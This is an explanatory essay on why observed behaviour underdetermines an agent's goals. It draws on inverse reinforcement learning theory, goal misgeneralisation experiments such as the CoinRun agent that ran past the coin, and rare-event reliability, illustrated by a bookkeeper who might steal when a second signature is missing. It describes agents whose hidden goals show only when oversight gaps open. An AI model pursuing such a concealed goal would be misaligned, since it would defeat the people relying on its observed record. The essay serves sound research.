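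|---|---|---|---|
| Tired | Correct accounts | Takes the best action, but the quickest one on Friday afternoons | A reminder to ring on Fridays |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows the same routine whatever the reward | Nothing helps or harms |
| Greedy | To do exactly what the ledger shows | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Leaving the bookkeeper alone |
| Anti-greedy | To do anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Preventing whatever the bookkeeper is about to do |
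| Negated | Wrong accounts | Takes the worst action, but the quickest one on Friday afternoons | Booking every figure unchecked |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. In the greedy pair, the reward is 1 for the action that π takes in each situation and 0 for every other action.

The negated pair reverses both parts of the tired pair. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then does what p would do, so −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that −p(−R) = p(R).

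Suppose R gives 1 for a correct entry and −1 for a wrong one. On a Tuesday, ringing the supplier earns 1 and booking the figure earns −1, so the planner p chooses to ring. Under −R, ringing earns −1 and booking earns 1, but −p flips the signs of these rewards before choosing, so it also chooses to ring. On Friday afternoons, both planners take the quickest action regardless of the reward.

Noisy optimisers have the same ambiguity. If α is 1, a bookkeeper who gains 2.20 from each check will check nine times in ten. A bookkeeper who loses 2.20 from each check will do the same if α is −1, because the probability of checking depends only on α times the value. An observer who assumes that α is positive has already ruled out the second bookkeeper.

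This matters to someone who wants to act on the inferred goal. A policy's regret is how far its total reward falls short of the best available. Suppose an assistant enters 100 invoices for a bookkeeper and gets 70 right. The regret is 30 if the bookkeeper wants correct accounts and 70 if the bookkeeper wants wrong ones. The two regrets add up to 100 whatever the assistant does, so at least one is 50 or more. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved more generally in 2017 that every policy has at least half of the worst possible regret under some reward function, and Armstrong and Mindermann use this theorem.

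### Why a simplicity prior doesn't help

All five pairs give the ledger the same probability, so the odds between them stay at their prior values. Armstrong and Mindermann show why a simplicity prior need not favour the tired pair, even though the others look contrived.

Let K be the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and start with the simplest compatible pair. Applying its planner to its reward gives π, so a short addition turns a program for the pair into a program for π. Another short addition turns π into any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent pair, it wraps π in a planner that ignores its input and attaches a reward of zero. For the greedy pair, it builds the reward that pays for following π and attaches a planner that looks for the largest immediate reward. If these additions come to at most c bits, then

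K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c.

Negating a planner and a reward also takes at most c bits, and doing it twice restores the original pair, so K(p, R) and K(−p, −R) differ by at most c. If c is 10 bits, a simplicity prior can favour either the tired pair or the negated one by at most about 1,000 to 1, and observing more behaviour will not change the odds.

These proofs assume a language that can express the basic operations briefly, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a reasonable language. They argue that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, but state this as a conjecture and don't prove it. A realistic description of a person has to include the size of each bias. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The description also has to separate mistakes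 from preferences, and people disagree about where the line falls. Some change their minds about which of their own choices between gambles were rational. If the policy doesn't determine the answers to such questions, describing the true pair takes more bits than describing the policy.

The conjecture is plausible for people, but less so for simple machines. The shortest description of a chess program's play may well be a search procedure and the rules for winning. The true pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, but the prior still wouldn't favor it over them.

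One reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* objected that the constant c in the submitted version could be very large, which would make the result unimpressive. The reviewer also thought the submission hadn't justified assuming that the true pair stays complex once the policy is known, but found the reply on this point convincing. The published version still gives no number for c, and it acknowledges that the result fails in a language contrived to make the true pair short. The objection about c is fair when applied to the claim about the degenerate pairs, but it has less force against the negated pair, because reversing signs takes very little code in any ordinary programming language.

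Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which has the simplest reward possible, and limiting the planner alone doesn't exclude the greedy pair, which has a very simple planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but someone could then combine them, for example by treating the bookkeeper as indifferent in the mornings and greedy in the afternoons. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalising programs that run slowly, but this doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself.

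### Why more environments don't help

In the last section, bookkeepers with different goals behaved differently when software put the accounts in order every week. The observer could use this difference to tell their goals apart because they all had the same planner and the observer knew what it was. An observer who watches a perfect optimiser in enough different environments can learn its reward, except for its scale and an added constant.

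In every environment, an unknown planner can compensate for a different reward. After the firm installs the software, p still receives R, and −p still turns −R back into R before choosing, so the tired and negated pairs predict the same response. The degenerate pairs also still fit the agent's behavior, because one can treat a collection of environments as a single large environment with a single large policy and build an indifferent or greedy pair from that policy.

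Offering a bribe would not rule out the negated pair either. A bookkeeper who wants correct accounts and also likes money will book a wrong figure if the bribe is large enough. The negated pair predicts the same choice, because its bookkeeper dislikes money and chooses whatever is worst by their own goals. The observers could reject the negated pair if they already knew that the bookkeeper likes money, but that would be an assumption about the bookkeeper's goals, and they can't learn it from the ledger.

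### The contrast with physics

In the essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares compatible pairs with rival physical theories. Suppose someone proposes that tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence will ever favour general relativity over this theory, so the odds between them never change either. This does no harm in physics, because both theories give the same predictions.

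People who only want to forecast the bookkeeper's entries can likewise use any pair in the table, but people who want to help need to know which pair is true. If they believe the tired pair, they will remind the bookkeeper to ring on Fridays, and if they believe the negated pair, they will try to put errors into the accounts.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that the angel theory isn't always harmless, because someone who cares about the welfare of angels might act differently if they believed it. So the contrast depends on how people want to use a theory. Two theories that make identical predictions are interchangeable only for people who care about nothing but the predictions, and someone trying to satisfy another agent's goal cares about more than that.

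Another commenter gave a more realistic pair of theories. A person drinks coffee every morning and never takes heroin. One observer infers that the person would rather not drink coffee but can't wake up without it. Another infers that the person really wants heroin, since people who have tried it tend to want more, and is making a mistake by not trying it. With suitable models of human error, both theories can fit everything the person does. Nearly everyone would reject the heroin theory, but they would need grounds other than the person's behavior to do so.

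### Assumptions about how people go wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't provide these beliefs. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. For example, an observer might assume that tiredness makes people worse at getting what they want without changing what they want. This assumption favours the tired pair over an explanation in which the bookkeeper's goal changes at Friday lunchtime.

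Some of these assumptions concern what happens inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and calling with a strong hand. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think, from his confident manner, that his hand is stronger. These two explanations give her exactly opposite rewards, but neither requires her to be perverse. If the observers could read her decision procedure, they might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half. They would then conclude that she wants the money. But to reach that conclusion, they must know which of her internal quantities represents the chance of winning.

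A more detailed approach is to model specific human errors and infer them together with the goal. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in 2016 for agents with false beliefs or time-inconsistent preferences. Their observer considers a limited set of planners, which leaves out the degenerate ones. But if the agent makes an error outside this set, the observer has to explain it by changing the inferred goal.

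Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments in which Chan and colleagues tried many models of error from psychology. Wrong models could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. This is encouraging for anyone who can improve their model, though the results don't show when a model is good enough.

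Observers could also try to learn the agent's errors from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tested this in 2019 by learning the choice model and the reward in separate steps. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah's team concluded that the approach faces significant practical challenges. The approach also needs a starting point. Observers can learn the choice model from people whose goals are already known, but then they have to explain how they know those goals. Or they can start from a noisy optimiser and adjust it to fit the behaviour, which assumes that people are nearly rational.

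### When the choice model is wrong

Suppose the bookkeeper calls about 95 per cent of mismatched invoices for most of the week, but only 10 per cent on Friday afternoons. Two observers each assume a choice model and consider two possible goals: correct accounts all week, and correct accounts except on Friday afternoons. The table shows how often each observer expects a call on a Friday afternoon.

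| Observer's choice model | If the goal is correct accounts all week | If the goal excludes Friday afternoons |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes are equally common all week | 95% | 10% |
| Tiredness causes mistakes on Fridays | 10% | 2% |

Each Friday invoice gives the observer who ignores tiredness, on average, 3.4 bits of evidence that the goal excludes Friday afternoons. It gives the observer who allows for tiredness about 0.12 bits of evidence that the goal is correct accounts all week. After a hundred such invoices, the first observer has 343 bits of evidence for one goal, and the second has 12 bits for the other.

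Under Berk's result, observers whose hypotheses don't include the truth can become certain of one that predicts badly. Here both observers end up with explanations that predict the bookkeeper's behaviour perfectly, so neither has reason to suspect a mistake. Someone who was unsure about tiredness and initially gave the two explanations equal probability would still do so after watching the bookkeeper every Friday for a hundred years.

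*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows exactly how wrong the standard choice models can be before they mislead an observer with unlimited data. An observer who only wants a reward with the same best policies as the true one can use the noisy-optimiser model as long as the agent gives every action some probability and takes the best actions most often, even if its error rates don't follow the model's formula. The tired bookkeeper doesn't meet this condition, because on Friday afternoons the most common action isn't the best one. If the observer uses the perfect-optimiser model for the same purpose, the model has to describe the agent exactly.

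A wrong value of α does no harm if the observer's list of goals includes rewards of every size. If the bookkeeper checks nine times in ten, an observer who thinks α is 1 infers that a check is worth 2.20, and one who thinks it is 2 infers 1.10. They disagree about the scale of the reward but would rank all policies in the same order. The observer who misjudged the overworked bookkeeper earlier had only two goals to choose from, each with a fixed rate of calls, so couldn't explain the missed calls by a weaker preference for accuracy.

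### Small errors in discounting

Other small errors are more dangerous. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

They prove that, for the noisy-optimiser model, an arbitrarily small change in observed behaviour can move the inferred reward almost all the way across this scale. For example, a bookkeeper seems to like checking slightly if she checks 50.1 per cent of the time, but to dislike it slightly if she checks 49.9 per cent. The problem remains even if we rule out small rewards, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of potential shaping, which has no effect on behaviour.

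An error in the discount factor, however small, also removes any guarantee that the distance will be below 0.5, in any environment where actions make a difference. Suppose the bookkeeper can close the month at once or reconcile every account first. The bookkeeper's discount factor is 0.90 per week, but the observer thinks it is 0.91. The behaviour shows that reconciling is worth 2.20 more than closing at once. The observer could explain this by a reward of −907.80 for reconciling and 1,000 a week later, because

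0.91 × 1,000 − 907.80 = 2.20.

But with the bookkeeper's real discount factor, this reward makes reconciling worth

0.90 × 1,000 − 907.80 = −7.80,

and a bookkeeper who had it would almost never reconcile. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for observers who are slightly wrong about the effects of actions.

These results describe the worst case, so they don't show that inference usually goes wrong when the discount factor is slightly off. An observer whose prior concentrates near zero would give rewards of −907.80 and 1,000 hardly any probability. If the later reward were 10 instead of 1,000, the error in the discount factor would change the value of reconciling by only 0.10. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards might restore a guarantee, if the limits don't exclude the true reward. The theorem means that observers have to rely on their priors over rewards to keep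 the error small, and those priors may differ between observers even when the choice model is nearly right.

People may not have a fixed discount factor at all. Psychologists and economists have found that human choices fit hyperbolic discounting better, in which a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt). Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate it with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising has −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards has 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth

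−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

at the start, which is better than going home for nothing. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better.

Someone with these rewards may handle the change in different ways. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy it. An observer who assumes a constant discount factor can't explain the naive person's behaviour as a wish to get fit, because a consistent planner who expected to go home would not have paid the fee. If going home is worth nothing with or without a membership, this observer has to conclude that the person values buying the membership itself.

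Knowing the right model doesn't fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate show that for almost any environment and any true reward, some other reward produces the same behaviour in a noisy version of the naive or sophisticated agent, but has different best policies under a constant discount factor. The only exception is when that factor equals the agent's own discount over the first step. So even an observer who understands why the person skips the gym may not be able to tell what the person would do if their preferences stayed consistent over time.

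## What if rival goals agree in every situation seen so far?

The bookkeeper who wants wrong accounts but always does the worst thing for that goal behaves like the tired one in every possible situation. Goals A and T, however, would lead to different behavior if a transfer were unguarded. As long as the firm requires two signatures on every large payment, no such transfer comes up, so the odds between A and T stay at their prior values.

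The two observers started with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.60 for T. Once years of careful entries have practically ruled out S, their probabilities for T are 0.05 and 0.67. If the directors ask what the bookkeeper would do with sole control of the payments, the observers will give those same figures as the chance of theft, and they differ entirely because of their priors.

This does no harm for some purposes. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of an expert who demonstrates how to bake a cake in a particular kitchen. If the machine that learns from the demonstration will only work in that kitchen, any reward that produces the right behaviour there will do. But a different kitchen may offer new options, and two rewards that led to the same actions in the first kitchen can then lead to different ones. For use in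 a new environment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore want the observer's distribution to include the true reward, not just one that produces the same behaviour in the old environment.

### Beliefs that nobody tests

Forecasts merge only about what actually happens, and a mistaken belief can prevent the events that would provide evidence against it, as it did for the two shops that feared a price war. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine described this situation in 1993 and called it self-confirming equilibrium. Each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs fit everything the player sees but may still be wrong about how the others would respond to moves that nobody makes.

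Suppose the second signature costs the firm £2,000 a year in staff time, and a theft would cost £500,000. A director who thinks that dropping the rule would bring a 5 per cent chance of theft each year expects this to lose the firm £25,000 a year, and so keeps the rule. If the bookkeeper in fact has goal A, this director is too suspicious but still forecasts the ledger correctly every year, so the mistake can last indefinitely. A director who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent expects to lose only £500 a year, drops the rule and starts to get evidence. If this director is too trusting, the first theft will reveal the mistake.

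Nachbar (2003) points out in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* that players like those in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem can also keep false beliefs of this kind while they learn to predict how play will actually go.

This complicates Nachbar's proof that players' best responses often lie outside the strategies they can learn to predict. A player may respond poorly to an opponent without ever noticing. Nachbar therefore pairs each strategy with an "evil twin", an opponent's strategy against which a player who forecasts accurately would eventually notice the mistake. The honest bookkeeper is not an evil twin of the two-signature rule, because a director can forecast every entry correctly without discovering that the rule wastes £2,000 a year when the bookkeeper is honest.

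### When actions start to have different results

Goals that agreed before can also disagree when the agent has the same options but they lead to different results. Skalse and Abate study an observer who learns a reward in one environment and uses it in another. For any true reward, there is another that produces the same behaviour in the first environment but has any average values we choose for the actions whose results have changed.

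The proof takes a few lines. Write τ₁(s′) for the probability that an action leads to outcome s′ in the old environment, and τ₂(s′) for the same probability in the new one. Behaviour in the old environment depends only on the action's average reward there. So the alternative reward R′ has to satisfy

Σ τ₁(s′) R′(s′) = Σ τ₁(s′) R(s′) and Σ τ₂(s′) R′(s′) = x,

where R is the true reward and x is any number at all. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so if they differ at all, neither is a multiple of the other. Two such equations always have a solution.

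Suppose a check leaves the accounts in order 90 per cent of the time, and new software will raise this to 91 per cent. One bookkeeper gets 2.20 from every check, whatever comes of it. Another gets −41.80 when a check leaves the accounts in order and 398.20 when it doesn't. With the old software, the second bookkeeper's average is

0.90 × (−41.80) + 0.10 × 398.20 = 2.20,

so both check nine times in ten, as noisy optimisers with α = 1. With the new software, the second bookkeeper's average is −2.20, and this bookkeeper checks only one time in ten.

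As with a small error in discounting, a prior concentrated near zero would give such large rewards little probability. But larger changes in the success rate require smaller rewards. If the software raised the rate from 10 to 90 per cent, rewards of −2.75 and 2.75 would be enough, and the prior would give observers much less protection.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the result with an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour. If the floor dries, the agent always moves straight right, and the second reward now penalises going right. Skalse and Abate prove that if the results of actions change at all, even in a single state, there are rewards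 that fit the old behaviour but are as far apart in the new environment as their scale allows.

Observers can rule out this construction by assuming that the reward depends only on the situation and the action, not on the outcome. This works only if the assumption is true of the agent, and even then some ambiguity remains. The goal of checking the accounts and the goal of having them in order both satisfy the assumption, since their rewards depend only on the state of the accounts and on whether the bookkeeper checks. They still led to different behaviour once software put the accounts in order every week.

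### What behaviour can rule out

So far the observers have known how the agent's world works but not its reward. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider observers who can see the agent's utility in the data but not its beliefs about what causes what. They make three main assumptions:

- The agent acts as if it had a causal model of its world, and takes the decision with the highest expected utility under that model.
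- The agent is "grounded", meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision in the environment where it trained.
- The observers have unlimited data on the results of every decision, including the utility Y, which lies between 0 and 1.

Someone then changes the environment by fixing one of its variables. The agent is weakly predictable if at least one decision is worse than some particular alternative under every causal model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if ruling out all such decisions leaves only one.

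In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for a disease that also depends on blood pressure, which has two levels. In the training data, 40 per cent of patients have blood pressure at level 1. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients, and treatment 0 works for half of them. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who have taken a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1.

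The drug changes nothing for the 40 per cent who were at level 1 anyway. But there are no data on how the other 60 per cent would respond at that level, so the AI could believe that either treatment would cure all of them or none. It could therefore expect treatment 1 to succeed for 40 to 100 per cent of patients, and treatment 0 for 20 to 80 per cent. The advantage it sees in treatment 1 could be as low as 0.40 − 0.80 = −0.4, and in treatment 0 as low as 0.20 − 1.00 = −0.8. Neither number is above zero, so the observers can't rule out either treatment.

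Bellot and colleagues describe two models that fit the data equally well. In the first, treatment 1 helps 80 per cent of patients at the fixed blood pressure and treatment 0 helps 20 per cent. In the second, treatment 1 helps 40 per cent and treatment 0 helps 80 per cent. An AI with the first model gives treatment 1, and an AI with the second gives treatment 0.

Their first theorem covers the general case, in which the agent may also know something about the situation it is in. Write z for the condition that the change imposes and c for what the agent sees before deciding. The data rule out a decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

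u p / (p + q) > (u* p* + q*) / (p* + q*).

Here p is how often c and z occurred together when the agent took decision d, u is the average utility in those cases, and q is the share of cases in which z was absent. The starred letters are the same quantities for d*. The denominators include q and q* because all the cases without z might have ended up in situation c if z had been present.

The first fraction is the lowest utility the agent could expect from d, found by counting the observed successes and treating d as failing in every case where z was absent. The second fraction is the highest utility the agent could expect from d*, calculated as if d* succeeded completely in all those cases. If the first fraction is larger, the agent prefers d to d* under every model that fits.

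The condition becomes easier to read if the agent's decision doesn't affect how often c and z occur. It is then

(u − u*) × p > q.

To rule out d*, the advantage of d over d*, u − u*, multiplied by the share of cases with z, has to exceed the share without z. Since u − u* is at most 1, z must have been present in more than half of all cases. In the medical example, z was present in 40 per cent, so no results could have ruled out either treatment. With the same success rates and 70 per cent of patients at level 1, the data would have ruled out treatment 0, because 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, which is more than 0.3.

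This condition is hard to meet for rare situations. Suppose one payment in a thousand is a large transfer, and the firm wants to know what the bookkeeper will do with large transfers when no second signature is required. The left side of the condition is then at most 0.001. The firm can use the ledger to rule out theft only if it has already waived the second signature on more than 99.9 per cent of its payments, and then the setting would hardly be new.

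In the table, weaker assumptions about the medical AI give wider bounds. The observers could rule out a treatment only if one of the numbers were above zero.

| What the observers know | Lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 | Lowest possible advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's model fits the training data exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| It fits to within a total variation distance of 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
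| It fits exactly, but the AI has its own idea of success, which agrees with at least 90 per cent of recorded successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It fits exactly, but the change is of an unknown kind | −1 | −1 |

The third row is closest to the dispute about the bookkeeper, because the observers no longer know exactly what the agent values. Bellot and colleagues show that if the observers know nothing about how the agent's real utility relates to the recorded one, both bounds fall to −1 and past behaviour gives no information about the new setting. An observer who claims that a bookkeeper's idea of success agrees with the firm's 90 per cent of the time has to get that figure from outside the ledger.

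Observers can narrow the bounds with data from several environments, or with knowledge of the causal structure, such as that no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and recovery. The bounds treat every model that fits the data alike, however strange. Bellot and colleagues say this may be a limitation, and contrast their work with approaches that assign a probability to each model. Those probabilities would let an observer judge which treatment the agent is more likely to choose, but observers who assign different probabilities could still disagree about which one.

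### The agent that ran past the coin

Machine-learning researchers have produced agents with this kind of ambiguity, and they call the problem goal misgeneralisation. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) defines it as what happens when an agent seems to have learned its task but has learned a goal that coincides with the intended one only during training.

The standard example comes from Di Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "reach the end of the level" required the same moves. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the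 obstacles competently, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

Suppose two observers had watched 100,000 training levels, one convinced that the agent wanted the coin and the other that it wanted to reach the end. They would have had no reason to change their minds. Now suppose that, when the coin is in the middle of a level, an agent that wants the coin runs past it 5 per cent of the time, and one that wants to reach the end does so 90 per cent of the time. Each time the agent runs past the coin, the observers get about 4.2 bits of evidence that it wants to reach the end. Seeing this in four levels would overcome prior odds of 16,000 to 1 against that goal.

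Later experiments mostly changed the training to include situations in which the two goals lead to different behaviour. Di Langosco's team had already found that the agent misgeneralised less often when they placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to go for coins everywhere else too.

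In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels again ran past the coin. A second agent, using an algorithm called ACE, continued to learn on levels where the coin was not at the end. It received no reward on those levels, but it learned to pursue the coin. Without rewards, the agent could learn from those levels that the coin was not always at the end, but not which of the two its designers had meant it to reach. Something in the algorithm's assumptions must have favoured the coin, much as a prior would.

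A more recent paper, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), compares two training objectives. The usual one maximises average reward. If the coin is away from the end in only one training level in a thousand, an agent that always runs to the end lowers its average reward by at most 0.01 out of 10, and approximate training can easily leave such a small loss uncorrected. The alternative minimises the agent's expected regret in the worst case, which here is the rare kind of level where the same agent loses the whole reward. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible under the first objective, even when training comes close to the optimum, but not under the second. In tests on small grid worlds, agents trained with current regret-based methods misgeneralised less than those trained with the standard method, although the regret-based methods didn't always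 find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

These methods help designers who can create such levels in training. An observer who has only a record of behaviour can't add the missing situations, so they have to rely on the prior.

### Is the simpler goal more likely?

Observers who have to rely on a prior often prefer the simpler goal. That preference would have given the right answer in the experiment with coins in the rightmost fifth of the level. "Get the coin" and "go for the coin if it's in the rightmost fifth of the level, and otherwise run to the end" fit the training behaviour equally well. The second goal is longer in any ordinary language, and it was wrong about what the agent did when the coin was elsewhere.

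In the original experiment, a preference for goals with shorter descriptions could easily have misled an observer. At one bit per character, "get the coin" takes 12 bits in English and "reach the end of the level" takes 26, so the prior odds are about 16,000 to 1 for the coin, yet the agent ran past it. An observer who described the second goal as "go right" would need only 8 bits for it, and would have favoured the correct answer by 16 to 1.

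A simplicity prior works well when the process that produced the agent tends to produce goals that are short in the observer's language. Di Langosco's team suggest that running to the end "appears to be easier for the agent to learn" than finding the coin. If so, observers need to know what is easy for a neural network to learn. They can't find this out by counting letters, but they could by studying other agents that learned in the same way. For bookkeepers, they could look at how often people in such positions have stolen, though the records include only discovered thefts.

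Skalse and Abate describe how assuming simplicity could help when the environment changes. Suppose the true reward is probably simple, the observer looks for a simple reward that fits, and all the simple rewards that fit are close to one another in the way that matters. Then the observer's answer will probably be close to the truth. The first condition is a claim about the agent, and observers can't check it against behaviour on which all the rival goals agree. The last condition fails for the bookkeeper if A and T are both fairly simple.

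### Choosing without agreeing

The firm may be able to choose a policy even if its observers can't agree on the goal. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) write in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and treat it as the true one, without estimating the damage if it isn't. They propose instead choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit, which doesn't require assigning probabilities to the rewards.

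With the earlier figures, keeping the second signature costs the firm £2,000 a year if the goal is A and nothing extra if it is T. Dropping it costs nothing if the goal is A, and about £498,000 if the goal is T and the theft comes in the first year. Keeping the second signature therefore has the smaller worst-case loss. An observer with prior odds of 18 to 1 for A and another with prior odds of 2 to 1 for T can both accept this calculation.

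They still have to agree on which goals to consider. If one of them adds the possibility of a bookkeeper who would resign over the second signature and cost the firm £600,000, they would minimise the worst loss by dropping the rule, however improbable that bookkeeper is. Lazzati and Metelli also note that the smallest worst loss may still be too large to accept, in which case the observers need more data or a weaker guarantee. The firm's cautious choice also prevents it from getting that data, because the ledger will look the same under A and T as long as the second signature is required.

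## What if the telling actions are rare and the stakes high?

Suppose the two-signature rule has a gap. About one payment in 100,000 is a large transfer that the second signatory never sees, because of illness or a software fault. The gaps open at random, so the bookkeeper can't arrange them or wait for the best one, though an agent that could choose its moment would be a harder case. A bookkeeper with goal A handles such a transfer properly with probability 0.999, since even an honest person can send money to the wrong account. A bookkeeper with goal T notices the gap only half the time, so it handles the transfer properly with probability 0.5.

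All other payments give zero bits between A and T. If f is the share of situations that are decisive and D is the average evidence from each one, the average evidence per observation is therefore

f × D.

If the goal is A, D is 0.999 × log₂(0.999/0.5) + 0.001 × log₂(0.001/0.5), or about 0.99 bits. Multiplying by 1/100,000 gives about 0.00001 bits per payment. Ordinary payments distinguished goal A from goal S about 10,000 times faster.

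Each gap that passes without a theft gives almost exactly one bit of evidence for A. An observer who starts at 32 to 1 for T needs about 15 bits to reach 1,000 to 1 for A, so 15 such gaps are enough. But 15 gaps take about 1.5 million payments, or 120 years of work at fifty payments a day. In a forty-year career the bookkeeper meets about five gaps, and if all five pass without a theft, this observer has only just reached even odds.

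The wait also depends on how readily a bookkeeper with goal T would steal. If such a bookkeeper stole at only one opportunity in ten, each opportunity without a theft would give 0.15 bits of evidence against T, and the observer would need about 100 of them, or ten million payments.

A theft gives about 9 bits of evidence for T, enough to cancel nine clean opportunities. If the goal is T, the first theft comes on average at the second gap, after about 16 years, and the firm learns the agent's goal by losing the money.

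### Close probabilities and distant losses

Now suppose the bookkeeper works for a bank where unguarded transfers are common and misuse of any one of them would cost £1 billion. Two observers want to estimate the rate of misuse. The first has a Beta(1,1) prior, which spreads probability evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. The second has a Beta(0.01,1) prior, which puts most of its probability very close to zero. After n clean transfers, an observer with a Beta(a,b) prior gives the next transfer a probability of misuse of

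a / (a + b + n).

| Clean transfers | First observer's estimate | Second observer's estimate | Expected losses on the next transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.0099 | £500 million and £9.9 million |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | £1 million and £10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 | £1,000 and £10 |

After 1,000 clean transfers, the gap between the two observers' probabilities has shrunk from 49 percentage points to 0.1. But the ratio between them has doubled from about 50 to about 100, and it stays there after further clean transfers. If a safeguard costs £100,000 per transfer, only the first observer would buy it.

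This disagreement eventually fades for a single transfer. Both expected losses fall towards zero, and after a million clean transfers neither observer would pay £100,000. But a bank with a long clean record usually plans to make many more transfers. If it makes as many again as it has already made, the first observer expects about one case of misuse among them and the second about a hundredth of one, so their expected losses are about £1 billion and £10 million. These figures are the same after a thousand clean transfers as after a million.

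Only a misuse, such as a theft, brings the observers' estimates close together. If the next transfer after the first thousand is a theft, the estimates become 0.0020 and 0.0010, within a factor of two of each other. But if the true rate of misuse is one in ten million, the observers can expect to wait about ten million transfers to see one.

### Engineers and the clean test

Software engineers have the same problem when they must show that a system almost never fails. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, start from a rule for civil aircraft that allows fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10^9 hours. They assume that failures arrive at random at an unknown constant rate, and that the observer has a gamma prior over that rate, with parameters a and b. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving t more is

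((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a.

To represent an observer with no useful prior knowledge, they use a flat prior over all rates, which reduces this to t₀/(t₀ + t). This observer gives even odds that the system will survive for as long as it already has. To expect a median of 10^9 hours before the next failure, the observer would have to watch the system for 10^9 hours, or about 114,000 years, without seeing one.

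An observer with a more favourable prior needs less evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini show how much of the conclusion then comes from the prior. Suppose the requirement is a median time to failure of 10^6 hours and the system runs for 10^3 hours without failing. One prior that just meets the requirement after this test has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. Under that prior, the system already had a 45.8 per cent chance of surviving a million hours before the test, which raised the chance by about four percentage points, to 50 per cent. Among priors that just meet the requirement, those with a larger a are changed even less by the test. With a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, the chance was already 49.9 per cent.

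An observer might base the prior on the developers' track record. If n earlier products all succeeded and the observer began with a flat prior over the success rate, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this rule, a firm that has hired ten honest bookkeepers would give the eleventh an 8 per cent chance of being dishonest. Even this estimate assumes that the newcomer resembles the others, and nobody has a good measure of resemblance for software.

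In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by the argument twenty years later. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but engineers then have to worry about whether the test equipment would recognise a failure. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

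They now wanted more attention to the probability that a system has no faults at all. That probability can make a large difference to expected losses. Suppose a third observer at the bank is 50 per cent sure that the bookkeeper would never misuse a transfer and otherwise has the first observer's flat prior. After n clean transfers, the third observer's estimate of the probability that the next one is misused is 1/(n + 2)², while the first observer's is 1/(n + 2). The first observer's expected loss is therefore about 1,000 times the third's after a thousand clean transfers and 10,000 times after ten thousand, and the ratio grows without limit as they both see more clean transfers.

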